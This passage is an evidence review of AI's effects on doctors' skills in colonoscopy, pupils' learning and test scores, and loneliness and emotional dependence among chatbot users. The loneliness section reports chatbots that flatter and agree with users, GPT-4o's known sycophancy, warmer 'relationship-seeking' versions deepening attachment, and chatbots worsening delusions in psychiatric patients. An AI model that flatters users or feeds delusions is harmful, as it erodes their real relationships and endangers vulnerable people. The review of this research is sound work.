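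Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If both results are right, doctors' unaided performance may dip while they regularly use AI and recover once they stop. That would suggest the dip comes from a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study gives some evidence against even a temporary dip. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital for three years that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, although the same doctors worked in both. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors without access to AI.

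The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer in more than twice as many patients without AI as with it, and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers noted that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether a doctor saw them. They attributed the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients. This is reasonable, but such differences would also make their finding on deskilling less certain.

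### A trial that would settle it

The best design would introduce AI at many hospitals in random order, a few at a time. Researchers could use the hospitals still waiting to measure how detection rates change without AI. Hospitals with AI would switch it off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, so that researchers could keep measuring unaided performance. After a year or more, some hospitals would turn AI off for several months, because the possible explanations predict different results.

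| Explanation | AI-free days at hospitals with AI | Hospitals still waiting for AI | After AI is turned off for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or workload changed everywhere | Detection falls | Detection falls equally | No recovery because of the switch-off |
| Doctors pay less attention when they usually have AI | Detection falls | No change | Quick recovery |
| Doctors lose the skill of searching | Detection falls | No change | Slow recovery, or none |

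Such a trial would need about 3,400 examinations in each group to detect a fall of three percentage points from the Polish starting rate, and more once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors and hospitals. Researchers should also record withdrawal time, the size of each adenoma and the reason for the examination. Doctors who work at two hospitals could carry habits from one to the other, which would make the effect look smaller.

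The US Veterans Health Administration ran something close to this trial. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reported results from 42 facilities chosen at random to receive AI and 97 that had to wait. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that waited.

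Budzyń and colleagues also claim that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors who worked without it had already lost some skill from using it. Such a loss can't explain the Veterans result, because the comparison facilities had not received the devices.

But the Veterans study could not establish whether deskilling had occurred, because its data did not distinguish examinations done with AI from those done without it, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The agency has since bought the devices for all its facilities, which removes the comparison group. It could still turn AI off for a few months at randomly chosen facilities, and its 240,000 colonoscopies a year would provide plenty of data. This would be ethically difficult because patients examined without AI might lose some benefit, although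 *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it.

### Why most occupations can't run this test

Colonoscopy is unusually easy to study. Doctors perform the same task thousands of times, a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, and the AI can be turned off. Norway already keeps a national register of results that researchers can link to individual doctors. Checks may also get cheaper, since Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that assesses the procedure from video.

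Nobody keeps a comparable count of the flaws a lawyer spots in contracts or the bad assumptions a manager notices in a budget. Their cases differ too much for a simple rate to mean much, and their finished work doesn't show how much of it AI did. Researchers often have to rely on people's opinions of their own skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but these figures don't measure how well they work without it.

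Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with AI off and to audit performance with and without it separately. Other employers could adapt this proposal to measure how well their staff work without AI. A few times a year, a law firm could give a random sample of its staff a contract with known flaws to review without AI, and have the answers marked by someone who doesn't know the date of each test. The first round would have to come before the firm adopts AI. Firms that have already adopted it could still detect further decline, but they would have no record of how well their staff worked before.

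## A maths trial in Turkey and falling school test scores

The doctors in the Polish study already knew how to find adenomas, but a pupil who hands every algebra problem to a chatbot may never learn algebra. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for passing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It does little harm if the aid will always be available. At school, though, pupils benefit from working out the answers, and nobody needs the answers themselves.

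Schools also test pupils without help, which few employers do with their staff. Researchers can therefore run trials that end in an unassisted exam, and many countries have test scores going back decades. Some trials have found that chatbots reduce learning, and test scores have been falling, but chatbots may not be the reason for the fall.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers divided about fifty maths classes, with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11, into three groups. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version that drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers. The third practised without AI. There were four 90-minute sessions,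 according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. After practising, everyone took a test without AI.

The table sets the group without AI at 100, based on percentages from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The last column comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials that gives the number of pupils as 839.

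| Group | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI | Test difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 | −0.19 |
| Guarded tutor | 227 | About 100 | −0.01 |

The 17% drop and the loss of 0.19 standard deviations describe the same result. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a loss of 0.19 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. That is much less dramatic than "17% worse" sounds, but it is large for a few hours of practice.

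Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The pupils didn't seem to notice, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who had AI help were too optimistic about their learning. People's answers may therefore be unreliable in any study that asks them whether AI has affected their abilities.

Pupils who used the guarded tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as pupils who practised alone, but did no better on the test. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the safeguards reduced the harm rather than improving learning. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor held back answers and had teachers' input, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences.

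The trial randomised whole classes at a single school, so it has less statistical power than if it had randomised the 839 pupils individually. The test covered the topics pupils had just practised, so it shows that they learned less from those sessions, but not that they became worse at maths in general or that the gap was still there a year later.

### Programmers, essay writers and a survey

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked a few dozen programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they hadn't used before, and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to want this result.

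Programmers who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The trial didn't randomise how people used the assistant, so *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classes usage as observed only. Those who did better may have been more interested in learning, and the result alone doesn't justify advising everyone to ask for explanations.

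*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) attracted far more attention but is much weaker evidence. The researchers, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written.

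The session in which participants switched conditions is the one that matters for lasting effects, and only 18 people came back for it. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone pointed out that the people who had always written unaided had by then practised doing so three times, whereas those who had used ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time. Practice alone could explain the difference. Weaker connectivity also isn't a measure of learning. Copying out a phone number presumably takes less thought than working out a sum, but it isn't harmful.

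*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. The study relies heavily on self-assessment and can't show which came first. The size of the correlation is also a reason to doubt it. A difference of 0.19 standard deviations between two equally large groups, as in the Turkish trial, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09. The two studies measure different things, but it's hard to believe that everyday AI use has an effect several times larger than replacing pupils' maths practice with a chatbot. Age, education and the way people answer questionnaires probably account for much of the correlation.

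### Newer trials, with results in both directions

A well-designed AI tutor can help students learn. In a trial by Kestin and colleagues, undergraduates learned some physics material from an AI tutor and some in class. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* reports that immediate learning gains were higher with the tutor, even though the classes used active learning, a teaching method with a good record. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit across many more institutions, which makes it less likely that one gifted teacher or unusual course explains the result.

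Other recent work suggests the opposite. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance in maths and reading, but left them less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it. The paper's own study uses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems by how easily AI can do them, and accounts for whether pupils were supervised. Study time and the knowledge pupils gained both fell. The study wasn't randomised, so the result depends on nothing else having changed more for the problems AI can solve. But it's one of the few studies to follow ordinary use for years.

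These findings are compatible because the AI does different things in them. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) quotes Andreas Schleicher, who runs education at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as saying AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch". But pupils choose for themselves at home, where using AI as a crutch is free and gets the homework done sooner. A trial of a carefully designed tutor shows what a school could achieve by providing one, but judging AI's effect on a generation requires evidence about whatever pupils actually use.

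Most trials are also short. One at the Technical University of Munich, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, consisted of a single 90-minute programming exercise. Its analysis included only 275 of the 452 students randomised. With that many missing, the groups may have differed by more than chance before the exercise began. Another trial, at a Chinese high school, lasted five weeks and gave pupils AI feedback on their physics homework.

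*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial in which researchers measured progress from pupils' work during tutoring sessions, so they didn't have to wait for exams. The paper acknowledges that longer-term effects "will require a different approach", and recommends giving each pupil one type of support for several months before looking at standardised tests. If pupils switch between types of support, an exam at the end of the year can't show which one helped.

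### Test scores before and after ChatGPT

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science, usually every three years. The 2022 round took place before ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so it provides a baseline. By 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*.

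Average scores in 2025 were the lowest on record in all three subjects. The table combines three sets of OECD figures: the changes reported in *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the figures for the previous round, and the ten-year changes reported in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*.

| OECD average, change in points | Reading | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2022 | −10 | −15 | No significant change |
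| 2022 to 2025 | −14 | −9 | −3 (not significant) |
| 2015 to 2025 | −28 | −22 | −7 |

About half of the ten-year fall in reading scores, and about 60% of the fall in maths, came before ChatGPT was released. Reading scores peaked around 2012 and science scores in 2009. Maths scores stayed near their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply.

How much of the later fall needs explaining depends on how scores would have changed without AI. The gap between test rounds was four years before 2022 and three years after it, so maths scores fell slightly more slowly per year after 2022, while reading scores fell almost twice as fast. But the earlier period included the pandemic, and many people expected scores to recover afterwards.

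| If scores without AI had ... | Unexplained change in reading | Unexplained change in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Kept falling at their 2018–2022 pace | −6.5 | +2 |
| Stayed at their 2022 level | −14 | −9 |
| Recovered half of their 2018–2022 loss | −19 | −16.5 |

None of these is obviously right. Someone who thinks the pandemic caused most of the earlier decline should prefer the bottom row, and someone who blames a slower cultural change should prefer the top one. The test scores can't settle the disagreement, and something other than AI could account for the full amount in any row.

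US national tests give AI less to explain, at least in maths. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the average maths score of eighth-graders, who are about 13, fell by 8 points between 2019 and early 2022. By early 2024 it hadn't changed significantly. Their reading score fell by 3 points before ChatGPT and another 2 after it. (These points aren't comparable with PISA's.)

US maths scores on PISA show the same pattern. They fell by 13 points before ChatGPT, according to K-12 Dive, and by 2 points after it. Reading scores fell by 14 points after 2022, a much bigger change than in the national tests up to 2024. However, Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) notes that, because of problems with the US sample, pupils might be doing better or worse than the scores suggest.

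### Phones, closures and other suspects

*New PISA report reveals decline in student performance* (2026), from the teachers' union federation Education International, lists excessive AI use among the causes, along with shorter attention spans and a shortage of teachers. The OECD's own discussion of reading covers many possible causes and doesn't single out AI.

School closures may have contributed to the fall in scores, since the pupils tested in 2025 were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began. But the length of a country's closures is a poor predictor of how its scores changed. Sweden had no general closures between February and June 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and had no significant change. Absence may matter more, as the share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once every two weeks rose from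 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

In the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 28% of pupils said their classmates got distracted by devices in most or all science lessons. Nearly half attended schools that ban phones, up from 34% in 2022. But countries where bans spread further didn't have better trends in reading or science. Total leisure time on devices has fallen slightly since 2022, though more pupils now spend over an hour a day on social networks.

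Pupils were also reading less for pleasure well before chatbots. More of them said in 2018 than in 2009 that they read only when they had to. They have particular trouble with long texts, and between 2018 and 2022 their success rates fell most on questions that required them to evaluate and reflect on what they had read. These abilities, which many people fear AI will erode, were declining before the tools existed.

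More pupils are refugees or don't speak the language of the school at home, but the OECD found that changes in the student body don't explain the overall decline. Pupils also reported making less effort on the test, but the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* found little sign that fatigue caused the decline, because scores often fell even more among pupils who took the reading test first.

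Variables that correlate with the scores are easy to find. For example, reading scores fell more in countries where a growing share of pupils said other pupils had threatened them, with a correlation of −0.63. Few people would conclude that threats caused most of the worldwide decline, and a similar correlation for AI would deserve the same scepticism.

AI may affect test scores partly through some of these other possible causes. For example, pupils may read fewer long texts because a chatbot summarises them. Adjusting for reading could then hide part of AI's effect, just as adjusting for degrees could in the payroll study.

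### Pupils who use AI score lower

PISA 2025 also asked pupils how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. Those who never used them to summarise texts, research a topic or draft assignments generally scored higher in science than those who did. The headline in The Star, "School students who use AI get worse test scores", accurately describes this pattern, but many readers will take it to mean that AI lowers scores.

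The OECD says the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that AI harms learning, and may reflect who uses AI and how. For example, a pupil who struggles with an essay has more reason to ask a chatbot for a draft. Family background doesn't explain the gap, because non-users tend to come from poorer homes and would normally score lower. Scores also vary with what pupils use AI for. Among those who use it "to help me learn", weekly users score about as well as non-users from similar backgrounds, while daily and occasional users score lower. If AI simply harmed learning, occasional users should score higher than weekly users.

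Comparing groups over time avoids some of this selection. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among pupils from advantaged homes but only 4 among disadvantaged ones. Advantaged pupils use AI more often, so a harmful effect of AI might produce this pattern, which is probably the most suggestive in the PISA data. But losses the size of the one in the Turkish trial, about 19 points on the PISA scale, don't plausibly explain the 16-point difference. The share of pupils who suffered such a loss would have to be 84 percentage points higher in the advantaged group. Either the harm builds up over years and becomes much larger than in the trial, or other causes explain most of the difference.

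Comparisons between countries could help too. Japan and Estonia are high-performing systems where pupils use AI relatively little for schoolwork, yet their reading scores fell by 13 and 12 points, close to the average fall across the OECD. Two countries don't prove much, but researchers could compare AI use with changes in scores across all 74 systems with comparable data, and check whether countries with more AI use already had worse trends before 2022.

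### From 0.1 standard deviations to three points

Suppose that unguarded use of chatbots lowers learning by 0.1 standard deviations for a third of pupils, and that everyone else is unaffected. The standard deviation in PISA science is 99 points, so the average falls by

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 0.1 \times 99 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

or about 0.03 standard deviations. PISA would have trouble seeing this. Each round uses a partly different set of questions, and statisticians use the questions that rounds have in common to put the scores on one scale. This introduces a linking error, which the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* explains how to estimate. Testing more pupils doesn't remove it. The science average fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025 and the OECD doesn't count that as a significant change, so the margin of error must be at least about 3 points. An effect of the size in this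 example would be lost in it.

A three-point loss for every 15-year-old in a country would still be a serious problem. Pupils of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year, so three points is very roughly two months of learning, although the OECD warns against applying such conversions mechanically.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Pupils affected | Effect on each, in standard deviations | Change in the PISA average |
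|---|---|---|
| A tenth | −0.1 | −1 |
| A third | −0.1 | −3 |
| All weekly users (46%) | −0.19 | −9 |
| A third lose, another third gain | −0.1 and +0.1 | 0 |

The third row matches the fall in maths exactly, but this doesn't show that chatbots caused the whole decline. The calculation treats every weekly user as if they had been in the group that did worst in the Turkish trial, and it applies a loss on freshly practised topics to everything a pupil has learned by age 15. It would also predict a similar fall in science, unless pupils use AI much less for that subject.

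The trial may also overstate the harm of using AI for homework, because the pupils without AI spent the sessions practising. At home, some pupils would have copied from a friend or not done the work at all, and they lose little by copying from a chatbot instead. On the other hand, the trial lasted only four sessions, and pupils may offload their homework to AI for years. A pupil who hasn't learned to solve equations will find the next topic harder, so losses could compound. They could also shrink if teachers notice and move more practice into lessons. No existing trial is long enough to show which happens.

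### When AI does the homework

Homework marks might seem like a better source, because schools have far more of them than test scores. Unfortunately they no longer measure what they used to. Imagine a pupil who can solve 60% of problems alone and has a chatbot that solves 95%. If the chatbot does half of the homework, the mark is

$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 95 = 77.5$$

A year later the pupil can solve only 50% alone, but the chatbot does four-fifths of the work:

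$$0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 95 = 86$$

The mark has risen by more than eight points even though the pupil's ability has fallen by ten. Marks also distinguish less between pupils. At this level of AI use, a pupil who could solve 40% alone would get 84, and one who could solve 80% alone would get 92.

Real trials also show that better marks don't always mean more learning. The guarded tutor in Turkey more than doubled the number of practice problems solved without improving test scores. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tool raised homework performance in a trial with 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. A school that judged these tools by homework marks would consider both successful. Time spent on homework is also hard to interpret, because its 11% fall since 2022, to about 1.4 hours a day, could mean that chatbots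 are doing the work or that teachers are setting less of it.

PISA avoids this problem because pupils take it under supervision. The OECD's *Foreword* to the results notes that pupils don't revise for the test and that it doesn't affect their grades. This also gives them little reason to cheat, with the drawback that they have little reason to try hard.

Schools could compare each pupil's homework marks with their marks in supervised exams. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* did this and found that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in exams without it. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to AI, because the exams also differed in format, timing and how much was at stake. Homework marks were often higher than exam marks before ChatGPT too. A school with both sets of marks from before 2022 could check how much the gap has widened since then,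 but only if its homework and exams have stayed similar, and many schools have changed both because of AI.

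## Trials of chatbots, loneliness and emotional dependence

Schools can measure learning by testing pupils without AI, but researchers studying loneliness have to ask people how they feel. The answers depend on the season, a new flatmate or a break-up as well as on any chatbot. A randomised trial evens out such influences between the groups, but it only shows how using a chatbot compares with whatever the other group did instead, which has varied widely between trials.

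### Nine versions of ChatGPT

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

The trial randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of communication mode and conversation topic. Participants communicated with ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice that had a professional manner, or with a more expressive, engaging voice. Some chose their own topics, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

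The researchers measured four outcomes. Emotional dependence covers feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use. The last three columns of the table give regression coefficients that adjust for participants' initial scores.

| Outcome and scale | First average | Engaging voice against text | Personal against open-ended topics | More time per day |
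|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | 3.23 | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | None reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Across all nine groups, people were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less at the end of the month than at the start. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline includes any dependence that developed in that week.

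### Minutes that nobody assigned

In comparisons that adjust for time spent with the chatbot, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This adjustment undoes part of the randomisation, because the voices led people to spend more time with the chatbot. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so at six minutes a day the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with ordinary users of the engaging voice.

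The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the unadjusted difference. If the coefficient for time is per minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, the difference in dependence between the engaging voice and text is

$$-0.11 + 0.10 \times (6.16 - 4.35) \approx +0.07$$

The same sum for loneliness gives about +0.02. On this reading, people given the engaging voice ended up slightly more dependent than those given text, and no less lonely. Both differences are small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

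The result that heavier users fared worse is weaker evidence still, because participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes some of this selection, but it can't account for events during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and this would appear in the regression as a link between chatting and loneliness. The finding that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users has the same weakness.

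*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found some direct evidence of selection. People with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and told the chatbots more about themselves. However, network size had no clear link with how intensively people used chatbots overall. Selection may therefore affect what people use a chatbot for more than how much they use it. People with few friends aren't always lonely, so network size is only a rough measure of loneliness.

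A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning how long people use the chatbot each day, for instance by capping some at five minutes and asking others to use it for thirty.

### Compared with what?

Several experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they talked to a companion chatbot, in a single session and over a longer period, and compared the companion with less empathetic chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that companions relieve loneliness more than YouTube, journaling or a task-based assistant, and about as much as a human stranger does.

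The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial, led by the university, in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by around 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

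The chatbot's apparent effect depends on the comparison. Students who used it became slightly less lonely, but they did no better than students who kept a journal and worse than students who texted a person. For policy, the relevant comparison is with what people would otherwise have done with the time. A chatbot may help a little if it replaces an evening of videos, but it probably does harm if it replaces a conversation with a classmate.

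The result for human contact may not apply to other strangers. The review notes that the student pairs had briefly met face to face. New students also have unusually good reasons to befriend one another, and a texting partner on the same campus could become a real friend. According to the review, it is also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Trials with other comparison groups have had different results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks were no less lonely than people who played word games, although they reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, were less lonely after six weeks than students who were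 on a waiting list and got nothing. The benefit could have come from the wellbeing exercises that Flourish also guides people through, or simply from being offered help.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The larger trials suggest that the appeal of a chatbot fades faster than people's attachment to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied "relationship-seeking" AI, which jokes, expresses feelings and shows interest in the user as a friend would. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

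In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were largest at moderate warmth, and by the study's measure the typical model released in 2025 was only a little less warm than that.

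The warm versions did not improve people's mental health more than the cold ones. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the interval ran from −0.02 to +0.10. These intervals are much narrower than a trial of a few hundred students can give, but they apply only to the difference between warm and cold AI, because everyone in this trial, too, had a chatbot.

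Kirk and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a second group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. People who spent the month discussing politics with AI had slightly better emotional health than this group, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. They therefore suggest that a month of emotional conversations was a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But they didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so selection bias may have affected this comparison.

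The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their sadness at parting from the AI grew while they liked it less. That figure alone is weak evidence, since a quarter of people would land in this category if both trends went up or down independently at random. The randomised comparison is better evidence, and it implies one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Even this is borderline, because the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

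Sycophancy matters as well as friendliness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants who used a chatbot that flattered and agreed with them became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. When participants could choose, 55% picked the sycophantic version.

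### Taking ChatGPT away

People who have never used a chatbot are getting harder to find, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid users to stop, as earlier researchers had done with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services.

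The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. An effect of 0.10 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and didn't work noticeably longer hours, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly change.

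Most of these people used ChatGPT for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI replaces small requests for help that also keep people in touch, and some participants did describe such requests, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. If that is right, a chatbot could comfort someone on a lonely evening but leave them with less company over a year, and short trials of companion chatbots would detect only the comfort.

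One reason for caution is that participants knew which group they were in and could probably guess what the researchers expected. Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group, yet ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference among the 326 people who shared them. The records may be too noisy to show a difference, but participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Loneliness was self-reported too, so those answers could be biased in the same way. Another reason for caution is that 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Reweighting the data for dropout gave similar results, but it can only correct for differences the researchers had measured.

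The trial also offers evidence on whether heavy use causes loneliness. If it did, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping, but the benefit was unrelated to daily use. It was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Neither daily use nor account age was randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in many ways. Still, the result for account age is a reason to doubt that a month with a new chatbot can show the effects of years of use.

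Only observational studies cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people interacted less with other humans. Only 37% answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for the missing 63% depends on assumptions about why they left. A growing problem in someone's life could also have led them to turn to the chatbot and see less of their friends.

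### Harm too rare for a trial

Small changes in average loneliness are weak evidence about severe harm to a few people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

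At the second rate, a trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would expect

$$981 \times 0.0007 \approx 0.7$$

people with such signs in a given week, and there would be about an even chance of finding nobody at all. If different people showed signs each week, the month's total could approach three, still far too few to compare nine groups. Finding no cases among 981 people would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, over four times OpenAI's estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot had doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group.

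OpenAI says that detecting such rare conversations means tolerating some false positives, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Suppose that 0.05% of users really showed signs, and that the system caught four-fifths of them but also wrongly flagged 0.03% of all users. It would report 0.07%, and over 40% of the people it flagged would be false positives. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

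Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone, because people also develop psychosis and mania without it. If, for example, 0.5% of adults would have such symptoms in a given week without chatbots, and one in seven of them revealed the symptoms while using ChatGPT, OpenAI would find 0.07% even if AI had caused no harm. If only one in fourteen revealed them, this would account for half of the 0.07%, and AI would be one possible explanation for the other half. The background rate has to come from people similar to ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI's method can't provide it because people who don't use ChatGPT have no conversations to scan.

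### What psychiatric records can add

Medical records cover people whether or not they use AI. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians searched patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters judged the cases that involved psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports 73 such patients. The raters classed 28 as having AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it.

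Those 28 cases (0.013%) came from 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases, and it had rarely set off new ones. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the patients who had delusions about AI without using it. The researchers think people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are looking for explanations of their experiences. But first episodes tend to occur in young adults, who may also use chatbots more, so age could account for some of the difference.

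The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The timing is suggestive, but the months after the release make up more than half of the study period, and the number of ChatGPT users and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes how a Danish team similarly searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Notes on 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions. That is 0.07% of the patients, which matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence. The Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over the whole study period and covers several kinds of harm, including suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week.

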